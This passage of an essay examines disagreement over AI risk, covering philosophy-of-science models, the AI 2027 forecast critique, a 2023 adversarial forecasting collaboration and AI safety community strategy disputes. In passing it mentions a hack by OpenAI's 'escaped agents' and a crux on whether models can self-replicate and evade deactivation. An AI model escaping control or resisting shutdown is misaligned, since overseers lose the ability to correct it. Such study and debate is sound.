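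Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies. But mainstream doctors regard their opponents as quacks, and their opponents think Steere and his colleagues are influenced by industry. The dispute led to research, but after more than two decades the two sides were no closer to agreement and trusted each other less.

People also judge a source by its opinions on unrelated questions. O'Connor and Weatherall extended their model to cover this in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018). In the extended model, researchers who decide whom to trust by comparing their beliefs on several questions can split into factions whose members agree on all of them, even if the questions are logically unrelated. In the AI dispute, someone who dislikes the safety camp's politics or its ties to technology companies may discount its evidence about how AI systems behave.

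### Do the AI camps pursue different approaches?

Together, these models suggest that disagreement helps a field when its members actually pursue different approaches, when they share evidence and trust it enough to change their minds, and when they have time to wait for the results. The Lyme researchers pursued different approaches and had plenty of time, but they didn't trust each other's evidence enough.

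Kitcher's model covers alternative approaches to the same problem, but AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work on different problems. The best division of effort between them therefore depends on how much each problem matters. The model doesn't address that question, because it assumes that everyone has the same goal.

It applies better where the camps do share a goal, such as giving AI systems suitable values. It also applies to the argument about loss of control. Many safety researchers try to make AI systems controllable, while Narayanan and Kapoor have more confidence in society's ability to absorb shocks. Someone who thinks control is more likely to work should still want a few people working on resilience, because it might limit the damage if control fails. The benefit would be smaller if an AI powerful enough to escape control could also overwhelm every other defence, because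 both approaches would then fail together.

Much of the public quarreling doesn't meet even this condition. If two researchers insult each other online and then go back to the work they would have done anyway, the field's research is no more varied than before.

### Do they trust each other's evidence?

Most papers in each field never mention the other, but this doesn't necessarily prevent progress. In Zollman's models, researchers can be out of touch with nearly everyone and still learn the truth, as long as results eventually reach them. AI may be the kind of hard problem where some isolation helps, because there have been few serious incidents to learn from and nobody can run repeated trials of a catastrophe.

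Distrust is a greater danger. In the AI dispute, one side is accused of serving the industry and the other of not understanding the technology, and these charges resemble those in the Lyme dispute. Some of the distrust is reasonable. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems, and Hanna and Bender object that outsiders can't check it. O'Connor and Weatherall think it is sensible to doubt a source that seems to have been wrong before, but in their model each person's caution is enough to polarise the group.

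Still, evidence sometimes changes people's minds. After the incidents of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded a point about companies' precautions. They didn't have to trust anyone's forecast to do so, because the companies were reporting their own failures.

A dispute over AI 2027 is a better-documented case of criticism changing someone's work. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published this forecast in April 2025. It tells the story of AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, and nearly a million people visited its website within weeks. To support the date, the group modeled when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. One version of the model extended a trend in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people.

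That June a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal criticised the model in detail in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Much of the criticism concerned a curve on which task length keeps doubling, with each doubling taking 10 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6, and even an infinite number of doublings takes only 45 months. The curve therefore reaches infinitely long tasks before the end of 2029, whatever AI can do at the start. A Reddit user changed the starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the model still gave a median date of 2035. The 10 per cent figure strongly affected the result, yet the forecasters had barely justified it and had treated it as certain.

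Eli Lifland, who helped build the model, had checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, published that December, he and his colleagues acknowledged "a few outright errors". They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, under a bounty they had advertised.

Correcting the problems the two critics found, along with a few smaller ones, moved the median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30. Corrections that directly addressed titotal's points accounted for about nine months of that shift.

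The forecasters rejected most of the other criticisms. They even decided they should have given the accelerating curve more weight, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no upper limit on the length of task it can handle, and ordinary exponential growth would never reach that point. The exchange left the model with fewer mistakes, though the two sides still disagreed.

It helped that the code was public, so titotal could run it, and that both sides could recognise a bug. Politeness seems to have mattered less. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praised the substance of titotal's work but complained about the word "bad" in the title, and the forecasters still paid up. Titotal and the forecasters post on the same forums and have similar ideas about what makes a good argument. AI ethics and AI safety researchers have less in common, so this case is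 only weak evidence that they could do the same.

### Is there time to disagree?

People who expect dangerous AI soon can object that there is no time to wait and see which rival approach works. The AI Futures Project has since moved its forecast dates earlier again. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, another six-month gap like the one between titotal's critique and the full reply would take up a large part of the remaining time.

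The philosophers partly agree with this objection. Zollman recommends well-connected groups when speed is very important. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out that whatever keeps a field diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

To weigh the harm of delay, Kitcher compares putting everyone on the likelier of two theories now with splitting the group until the evidence settles the matter. Suppose the theories have probabilities of 55 and 45 per cent, and a true theory has an 80 per cent chance of being proved if enough people work on it. Kitcher counts backing the wrong theory as a loss equal to the gain from backing the right one, so committing everyone to the likelier theory is worth 55 minus 45, or 10 per cent of the value of being right from the start. Splitting the group is worth 80 per cent of the value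 of being right later, so it is the better choice unless the delay destroys more than seven-eighths of the value.

If the probabilities are 90 and 10, the favourite immediately yields 80 per cent of the full value, and splitting can't beat that. So the case for ending the argument depends on both how one-sided the evidence is and how urgent the problem is. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that AI will soon escape human control has good reason to stop debating. Narayanan would reject both the probability and the timing, so the calculation can't persuade him.

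Short timelines are a stronger argument against slow communication than against variety. In the example with ten researchers, the three on approach B worked at the same time as the other seven, so they improved the group's chances without delaying anyone. A tight deadline would change this only if B needed more people or more years than it could get. The three would then be more useful on A. Otherwise, people who expect short timelines should want researchers to try several approaches at once and publish their results quickly.

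Governments have less room to pursue competing approaches in policy than in research. They can fund research on both control and resilience, but they can't both halt the largest training runs and let them continue. If they have to choose before the evidence is in, some of their advisers will still disagree, and waiting for them to agree means choosing to let the runs continue.

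## Can structured debate bring opponents closer together?

Most arguments about AI risk happen in public, where people can attack a view without showing that they understand it. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a joint study to find or test the source of their disagreement. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran one on AI in April and May 2023.

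The institute had already tried persuasion on a larger scale in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people. Some were experts on particular dangers, and others were "superforecasters", who have unusually good records at predicting events a year or two ahead. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group moved the other much. Critics complained that the participants hadn't engaged with each other enough, or that the organisers hadn't recruited people who could argue well for worrying about AI.

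### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes a second attempt, designed partly to answer those complaints. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers, whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which also funded the project, recommended some of them.

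Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for questions that might settle the dispute. The sceptics also read a long series of essays on why this century might be decisive, and questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government agency and Open Philanthropy.

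Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent.

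The debate contributed little even to this modest convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The project had no control group, so nobody knows what the participants would have believed if they had only followed the news.

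Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the gap. The two sides might not understand each other's arguments. They might expect different things to happen by 2030, or over a much longer period. Or they might have different outlooks on matters well beyond AI.

### Did they understand each other?

At the end of the project, participants wrote down the best arguments on both sides. The concerned group could explain the sceptics' arguments that killing everyone is hard and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics could explain instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would try to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve its goal. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the groups disagreed.

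However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the other side left out the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that humanity will survive only if many things go right. The sceptics omitted it even though it mirrors their own favourite argument, that extinction would require many things to go wrong.

Suppose four independent things each have a 30 per cent chance of going wrong. If a catastrophe happens only when all four go wrong, its probability is 0.8 per cent. If any one of them is enough, the probability is 76 per cent. Two people could agree on the odds of every step and still disagree this much about the overall risk, so someone who can list an opponent's arguments may not understand how they fit together.

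### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of around 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would have to be if the event didn't happen.

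An event is a good crux only if it has a realistic chance of happening and would change someone's mind. The researchers' measure, the "value of information", accounts for both. In one example, Alice thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 35 per cent chance that by 2030 AI will be able to copy itself and avoid being shut down. If AI gains that ability, her estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28 per cent. If it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7 per cent, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 20 per cent.

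The measure uses a scoring rule that penalises forecasters for being surprised. Someone who gave probability p to what actually happened pays a penalty of −log₁₀ p. The penalty is 0 for a forecaster who was certain and right, and 1 for a forecaster who gave the event only a 10 per cent chance. With a forecast of 20 per cent, Alice expects to pay (0.2 × 0.699) + (0.8 × 0.097), or 0.217. The same calculation gives her expected penalty after she learns the answer to the crux:

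| | Chance | Alice's estimate of catastrophe | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before she knows the answer | | 20% | 0.217 |
| AI gains these abilities | 35% | 28% | 0.258 |
| AI doesn't gain them | 65% | 15.7% | 0.189 |
| Average once she knows | | 20% | 0.213 |

Learning the answer to the crux would reduce Alice's penalty from 0.217 to 0.213, a difference of 0.0045 before rounding. Knowing for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe would reduce it to zero. The crux therefore gives her about 2 per cent of the benefit of certainty, which is roughly as good as the concerned group's best short-term questions.

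Learning the answers to six of the questions wouldn't have changed what the median member of either group thought about extinction. The six included questions that people argue about, such as whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year, whether the government would require companies to test AI systems before release, and whether AI would become a partisan issue.

Each group's most informative short-term question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group most wanted to know whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk, a question that was completely uninformative for the median sceptic. The sceptics cared most about whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants weren't simply deferring to their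 friends, but thought that whatever persuaded people they trusted would persuade them too. Still, the pattern resembles O'Connor and Weatherall's models, in which people give less weight to evidence from those they disagree with.

### Why the best crux closes so little of the gap

A question can be informative without bringing two people together, so the researchers also measured how much each question would reduce disagreement. The best question by this measure was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being deactivated outside the laboratory.

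Rosenberg and colleagues compared every sceptic with every concerned participant, which made 121 pairs. In the median pair for this question were a sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk of catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
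| Risk if evaluators find them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators found the abilities, Blake and Yael would move further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly more at all. If they didn't, the two would move closer, mainly because Yael would become less worried. The researchers combined the pair's forecasts to put the chance of finding the abilities at 22 per cent. At that probability, the gap should shrink by about one point on average, to 21.7 points. The reduction is 5.35 per cent on the researchers' logarithmic scale.

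The reduction would be zero percentage points if Blake and Yael agreed on how likely the finding was. Each person's two possible future estimates must average to their current one, so the gap between Blake and Yael would also average to its current size. A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only when people disagree about how likely the event is, and it works best when they agree on what the event would mean.

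The researchers invented an ideal case in which one person puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 40 per cent. They differ only because the first sees a 1 per cent chance of explosive economic growth by 2030 and the second a 44 per cent chance. Both believe that such growth would make catastrophe 90 per cent likely and that without it the risk would be under 1 per cent. By 2030 they would know whether the growth had happened, and they would agree almost completely. Nobody found a real question like this, because the two groups also disagreed about what the evidence would mean.

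The sceptics' low estimates limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently see more than a 10 per cent chance of later putting it above 1 per cent. The 2030 deadline was another limit, because it was only seven years away and the disagreement was about the whole period to 2100. Participants also considered each event separately, so nobody knows how they would react if several alarming events happened at once.

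### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups were closer when they considered more outcomes and a longer period. At a participant's suggestion, the researchers asked about a set of bad results from AI: extinction, the loss of half the world's population, or a fall in people's average rating of their own lives to below four out of ten. These were the median estimates:

| When one of these outcomes happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
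|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(Each row has its own median, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median estimate of 90 per cent among the sceptics and 88 per cent in the concerned group. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450, if at all. Some sceptics thought that a few important tasks would still need people and that robots would improve more slowly than software. The sceptics also gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group.

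This agreement is weaker than it appears. The outcomes listed range from extinction to a crowded but miserable world, so two people who both say 30 per cent may have very different futures in mind. When the researchers asked whether AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two groups' medians were 32 per cent and 1 per cent. There is no evidence that anybody can forecast a thousand years ahead, and participants in both groups admitted that they were guessing.

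The sceptics in the survey weren't complacent. They thought there was a 4 per cent chance that people's misuse of AI would cause a large fall in well-being by 2100, twice the concerned group's figure. One of them wrote that a 1 per cent chance of AI killing most people and a 25 per cent chance both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Anyone who accepts Price's rule about disasters would agree, so for some policies the gap between the two groups may matter less than the argument about it suggests.

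### Is it a difference in worldview?

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement has little to do with AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that long theoretical arguments usually turn out to be wrong in practice. The concerned group were more willing to trust such arguments. They also reasoned from the precedent that a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others when it arrived, as humans were for large mammals on most continents.

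This explanation has the least evidence, because the researchers inferred it from what participants wrote and didn't test it. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that nobody knows whether the concerned group trust long theoretical arguments in general or only about AI, which might be special pleading. Another suggested that they rely on theory because of what they are trying to prove. A sceptic can point out that AI has never wiped anyone out, while someone who predicts an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from the past. The researchers would like to repeat the exercise on another subject, which could show whether the same people reason the same way about, say, pandemics.

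### How the forecasts have fared

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The experts and the superforecasters had both underestimated AI. On four questions about AI's performance in tests and competitions, the experts had given what happened an average probability of 24.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. The biggest surprise was in July 2025, when AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The experts had put the chance of that at 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent.

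The more worried group did better on AI, though neither did well. But all four results reflect the rapid improvement of the same kind of system, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide. Individual forecasters didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change. Most importantly, people's accuracy was unrelated to their estimates of existential risk.

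The results do weaken one argument for siding with the sceptics. A reader of the institute's summary of the 2023 debate had argued that if the case for AI risk can't persuade people with such good track records, it is probably a poor case. Those track records now look less impressive on AI. But someone could have been badly wrong about the olympiad and still be right about extinction, because an AI that excels at mathematics won't necessarily try to seize power.

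### Has anything in 2026 settled a crux?

One crux that now looks settled is whether an AI system would, by 2030, be responsible for solving any of a list of famous mathematical problems, including the Millennium Prize problems and those still open from David Hilbert's list of 1900. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis developed with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is on both lists, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Computers had checked all 17 million lines of the proof by the next day.

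Under the question's rules, a panel must decide whether the key steps came from prompting an AI. Yes seems a safe prediction, since Alpöge says Claude made advances that went beyond Alpöge's own command of some of the mathematics. OpenAI had also released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in September.

The sceptics had given this a 20 per cent chance and the concerned group 10 per cent, but neither expected it to change their estimates of catastrophe much. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12 per cent if AI solved such a problem and 0.10 per cent if it didn't. For the concerned group the figures were 20 and 24 per cent, so they expected to be slightly less worried if AI succeeded.

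Yudkowsky reacted in the opposite way. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* quotes him calling the proof the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The article also considers the possibility that the ability to prove theorems doesn't carry over to messier work, so that an AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The crux has a clear answer, but people still disagree about what that answer means.

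People may also be poor judges of how they will react. The participants had spent only ten minutes on the mathematics question. For another question, they twice estimated the chance of existential catastrophe if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. The concerned group's median estimate fell from 37 per cent after ten minutes' thought to 17 per cent after about an hour's, perhaps because some of them had realised that early disasters might frighten governments into acting.

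The crux about METR is harder to judge. The Hugging Face hack by OpenAI's escaped agents is relevant, but it doesn't by itself meet the question's terms, which require evaluators to conclude that leading models can also plan their own replication, gather resources and evade deactivation.

### Betting on it

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano both fear an AI catastrophe, but they disagree about how it would develop. Yudkowsky expects AI to improve in sudden leaps, while Christiano expects progress to speed up in a way people can see coming. In a long debate that began in 2021, they looked for a prediction that would separate their views, and chose whether AI would reach gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 per cent and Yudkowsky above 16 per cent.

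Yudkowsky won, but the result was weak evidence for his wider theory that AI improves in leaps. Assuming the probabilities were exactly 8 per cent for Christiano and 16 per cent for Yudkowsky, someone who had previously found the two men equally credible should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. If AI had failed, the same person should have favoured Christiano by only 52 to 48.

A bet forces people to write down a definite prediction and a deadline, so the loser can't reinterpret the prediction later. It takes much less effort than eight weeks of moderated debate. But the two sides need a near-term event that they predict differently, and the 2023 project found few that mattered. A bet on extinction is pointless because nobody could collect the winnings if it happened.

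### Unfamiliarity, causes and values

Researchers who study the dispute from outside have proposed other explanations. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts in 2025 and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned were the least familiar with such safety concepts, which suggests that some experts dismiss AI safety because they don't know its arguments. Lack of concern could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who aren't worried about AI have little reason to read about its dangers. Despite this unfamiliarity, 78 per cent of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

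The survey at the Harvard book event gives this explanation some support. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates of the risk and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. However, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that before the event, people who knew more about the arguments weren't noticeably more worried than people who knew less. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the paper, also gave the talk, and the second survey came straight after it.

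Information can evidently change newcomers' views, at least for an evening. But a lack of information doesn't explain the gap in the 2023 project, where the sceptics studied the subject for a median of 80 hours and could explain instrumental convergence to others, but barely changed their views.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper from December 2025, examines arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's interview podcast. It uses language models to sort the premises into definitions, facts, moral claims and claims about causes. It finds that the disputes over existential risk and jobs were mainly about causes, and that moral disagreement played little part in either. On existential risk, optimists tend to think people can design a complex system to behave as they intend, while pessimists tend to think such systems develop behaviour nobody designed. The dispute over jobs was about whether earlier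 waves of technology are a good guide to the effects of AI.

These findings fit the 2023 project, whose participants disagreed about how quickly AI would surpass people, what goals it would develop, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. These are all questions about cause and effect. The causal explanation and the worldview explanation may describe the same thing, since someone who distrusts theory and trusts precedent will naturally expect AI to behave like earlier technologies.

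Neither study could easily have found disagreement over values, though. The podcast study compares "doomers" with "boomers", who argue about whether AI will be a disaster or a triumph. Participants in the 2023 project mostly gave probabilities, and people with opposite moral views can give the same probability. Whittaker's complaint is about whose danger society takes seriously, and an estimate of extinction risk would not resolve it. Causal assumptions therefore go far in explaining why optimists and pessimists disagree about extinction, but they explain less of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics.

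### Did the debate fail?

People who take part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects also often keep their original views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025) asked scholars whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34 per cent reported a change, 24 per cent reported none and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Several in the last group had learned when each side's theory held. One objected to the question, arguing that scientists' prior beliefs are irrelevant to science.

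The AI participants couldn't make progress by running an experiment together, as many of those scholars did. They mostly exchanged arguments, and a well-informed person who hears few new facts has little reason to change a considered estimate. If the aim was a shared estimate, the project failed, and it took roughly 1,200 hours of participants' time if the medians are typical. But it also produced a list of popular arguments that these people didn't need to have, and recorded predictions that can mostly be checked around 2030.

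The project's designers may have sought agreement on the wrong thing. They concentrated on what participants expected, and much less on which policies they would support. A sceptic who thinks that a 1 per cent risk and a 25 per cent risk call for the same response doesn't need to settle the number before working with the other side. The AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* teams later took the more practical approach and wrote a joint essay about what they already agreed on.

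## How does the AI safety community treat disagreement among its own members?

Members of the AI safety community have long disagreed about strategy. Some work at AI companies, or closely with them, to make their systems safer. Others think this speeds up a race that ought to stop. In an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, the physicist Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, asked readers to choose between "Race to superintelligence safely" and "Don't race to superintelligence".

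Tegmark's test was his institute's new statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all signed the extinction statement of 2023. Tegmark says he invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the new one, and none did.

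### Should safety researchers help AI companies?

People who work with the companies argue that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do. If the most worried researchers leave, less worried ones will replace them, and those who left will lose access to the strongest models. Coxon attributed a version of this view to his former colleagues at Anthropic. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), he says that they understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first", because they don't trust any rival to be as responsible. Hubinger agrees with Coxon about the danger but has stayed at Anthropic, which he says "is trying its best" (quoted in Stanciuc).

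But every company can say this about its rivals, so the argument can keep a race going even if everyone who makes it is sincere. A commenter on *Plan 1 and Plan 2* (2025), a response to Tegmark's post, was harsher, blaming Amodei for helping to start the race that Anthropic now gives as its reason to continue. Safety work can also speed up the race by making AI more useful. For example, safety researchers helped develop the method of training AI systems on people's preferences between answers, which OpenAI used to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT.

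People who want to stop the race to superintelligence argue that nobody knows how to control one, so developers should have to show that it is safe before they build it. Tegmark compares this to medicines, which companies can't sell until independent experts have approved them. Opponents mostly doubt that a ban would work. An OpenAI employee replied to Tegmark that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, or of what counts as working on it, and that a ban would lead developers to work in secret, where nobody could check the safety of what they built. Another commenter asked how governments would enforce a treaty broader than any now in force while there is a war in Europe and a confrontation with China.

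Tegmark thinks lawmakers can settle the definitions once a ban has enough political support. One of his defenders pointed out that biologists followed a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in 1975 although no law required it. But those biologists weren't preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2* argues that making AI safe during a race and stopping the race by international agreement needn't be competing strategies. Its author is pessimistic about controlling superintelligence and wants an agreement, but sees far more money going into making AI safe during a race. Even someone who thinks stopping the race is less likely to succeed might therefore conclude that the next donation would do more good there. Kitcher makes the same argument for splitting work between approaches, since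 one more person usually adds less to a crowded approach than to a neglected one.

Unlike Kitcher's approaches, though, working on companies' safety teams and campaigning for a ban might interfere with each other. If safety teams make the companies look responsible, each new recruit makes a ban less likely. The campaign for a ban, in turn, would undo the safety teams' work if the ban drove development into secrecy. Much of the dispute depends on the size of these effects, which neither side has measured.

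The disagreement also depends on technical questions. One forum regular, who is campaigning for an international agreement, listed points on which well-informed colleagues remain unconvinced. They include whether AI systems will become harder to correct as they become more capable, whether an AI could suddenly improve itself beyond anyone's control, and whether a long pause would become unstable. The commenter had taken some of these colleagues through the whole argument step by step, and they still rejected a few of the steps. Much the same happened with the sceptics in the 2023 forecasting project.

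### Arguing in the open

The community handles disagreement mainly through long public exchanges, which are sometimes harsh. In the LessWrong discussion of Tegmark's post, one commenter called it "bad form" to encourage factions on the site and wanted people to argue about particular beliefs instead of choosing sides. Another disliked polarisation but disliked the prospect of their loved ones being killed even more, and thought it was sometimes right to shame people. A third said that people who claimed to support both strategies were "fake". When challenged, this commenter conceded that "mostly fake" might be more accurate, then argued with the challenger about whether the difference mattered.

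Safety researchers accuse each other of bad faith, much as they and ethics researchers accuse one another, but here the accused were in the same discussion and could answer at length. That doesn't mean they changed their minds. One participant used to believe in building superintelligence before somebody evil did, but gave up that belief after realising how hard it would be to make it safe. Another replied that nobody had found a faster way to explain this difficulty than letting people try it for themselves.

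LessWrong also tries to stop readers from punishing views they dislike. Since 2022 it has had separate votes on comments for quality and agreement. A comment might score 30 for quality and minus 12 for agreement, so its author could see that readers found it useful but wrong, which would not be clear from a single score of 18. There is little evidence on how well readers keep the two judgements separate. Users with a high standing on the site also cast heavier votes, so the system favours opinions that established members consider worth hearing. LessWrong has a sister forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and careers, and has funded much of AI safety. The writer who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* there expected downvotes for claiming that most of the movement's money and influence was on the side of racing.

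Members also publish their risk estimates, which makes disagreements easier to see. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with safety researchers, asked each for a best guess at the probability of an existential catastrophe. Estimates differ widely even among people with similar jobs. Hubinger's is above 10 per cent. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put his at 70 per cent without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

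These estimates may not be independent, however. On 10 September 2026, soon after Hubinger's post, Mikita Balesni of OpenAI wrote that AI was ">10% likely to kill all humans", which is almost exactly what Hubinger had written.

The community pays for criticism as well. In 2022 a contest for criticism of effective altruism gave $120,000 to 31 of its 341 entries, including a review of an influential forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. The following year Open Philanthropy paid $225,000 for six essays on AI risk, all of which argued that AI was less dangerous or further off than many in the field assumed. These prizes are good evidence that critics can be heard and paid by the people they criticise, but weaker evidence that the criticism has any effect. The best-documented case of criticism having an effect is still the dispute over the AI 2027 forecast.

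### Who pays, and who knows whom

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) are less impressed by these practices. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, they examine the community's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and argue that these activities build the community and hold it together as well as producing its knowledge. If so, a prize for criticism also brings critics into the community and lets the sponsor decide which criticism is good.

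In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, responded to critics who thought that year's contest favoured people who accepted the movement's basic assumptions. He argued that institutions often enjoy sweeping criticism because they can applaud it and carry on as before, whereas criticism of a particular number or project is harder to accept and more useful. The AI 2027 case supports his view, since the criticism that changed the forecast was about specific errors. But a bounty for errors will not settle sweeping questions such as whether safety researchers should work at AI companies at all.

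Dissent on such questions can put funding at risk because so much of the field's money comes from a few sources, above all Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, published a critique of their own field. They wrote that senior scholars had privately worried that criticising central figures in effective altruism would lose them funding. Cremer and Kemp didn't know whether the worry was justified, but it could have kept people quiet even if it wasn't. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* reaches no firm conclusion about why so little money goes to stopping the AI race, but suggests that Open Philanthropy may have opposed the idea or simply felt uncomfortable going beyond mainstream opinion.

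Deference is harder to measure than funding, but the concerned group in the 2023 forecasting project gave a lot of weight to whether five named safety researchers would change their minds. If many people defer to the same five researchers, a mistake those researchers make will spread widely, as misleading results do in Zollman's densely connected groups.

Friendships and jobs overlap too. Three of the six members of Coxon's British mathematics olympiad team later worked for AI companies, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. As a young man in London, Coxon went to parties at the same house as the future head of Anthropic's national security testing. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* suggests that such closeness spreads opinions, so researchers who sincerely want to help come to share the reluctance of colleagues who care more about status. People who publicly call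 for the race to stop may also have friends who would lose their jobs if it did.

But these connections can also make dissent easier. Joe Benton, one of Coxon's olympiad teammates, left Anthropic's safety team for METR shortly before Coxon left. After deciding to leave, Coxon asked friends and members of the safety community for advice, and they helped spread his warning. Accelerationists cite this as proof of a coordinated plot, but Coxon says he made the decision alone.

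In his post, Tegmark tried to help company employees get around the fear of speaking first by inviting them to email him a promise to sign the statement if, say, five or ten colleagues did too. Someone at a leading company had told him he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career. The OpenAI employee in the discussion replied that nobody there should feel intimidated, and that as far as he knew, colleagues who had signed an earlier petition for AI regulation had faced no pushback. Another commenter thought people might be worried about how the company would treat them in future.

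### What employees are free to say

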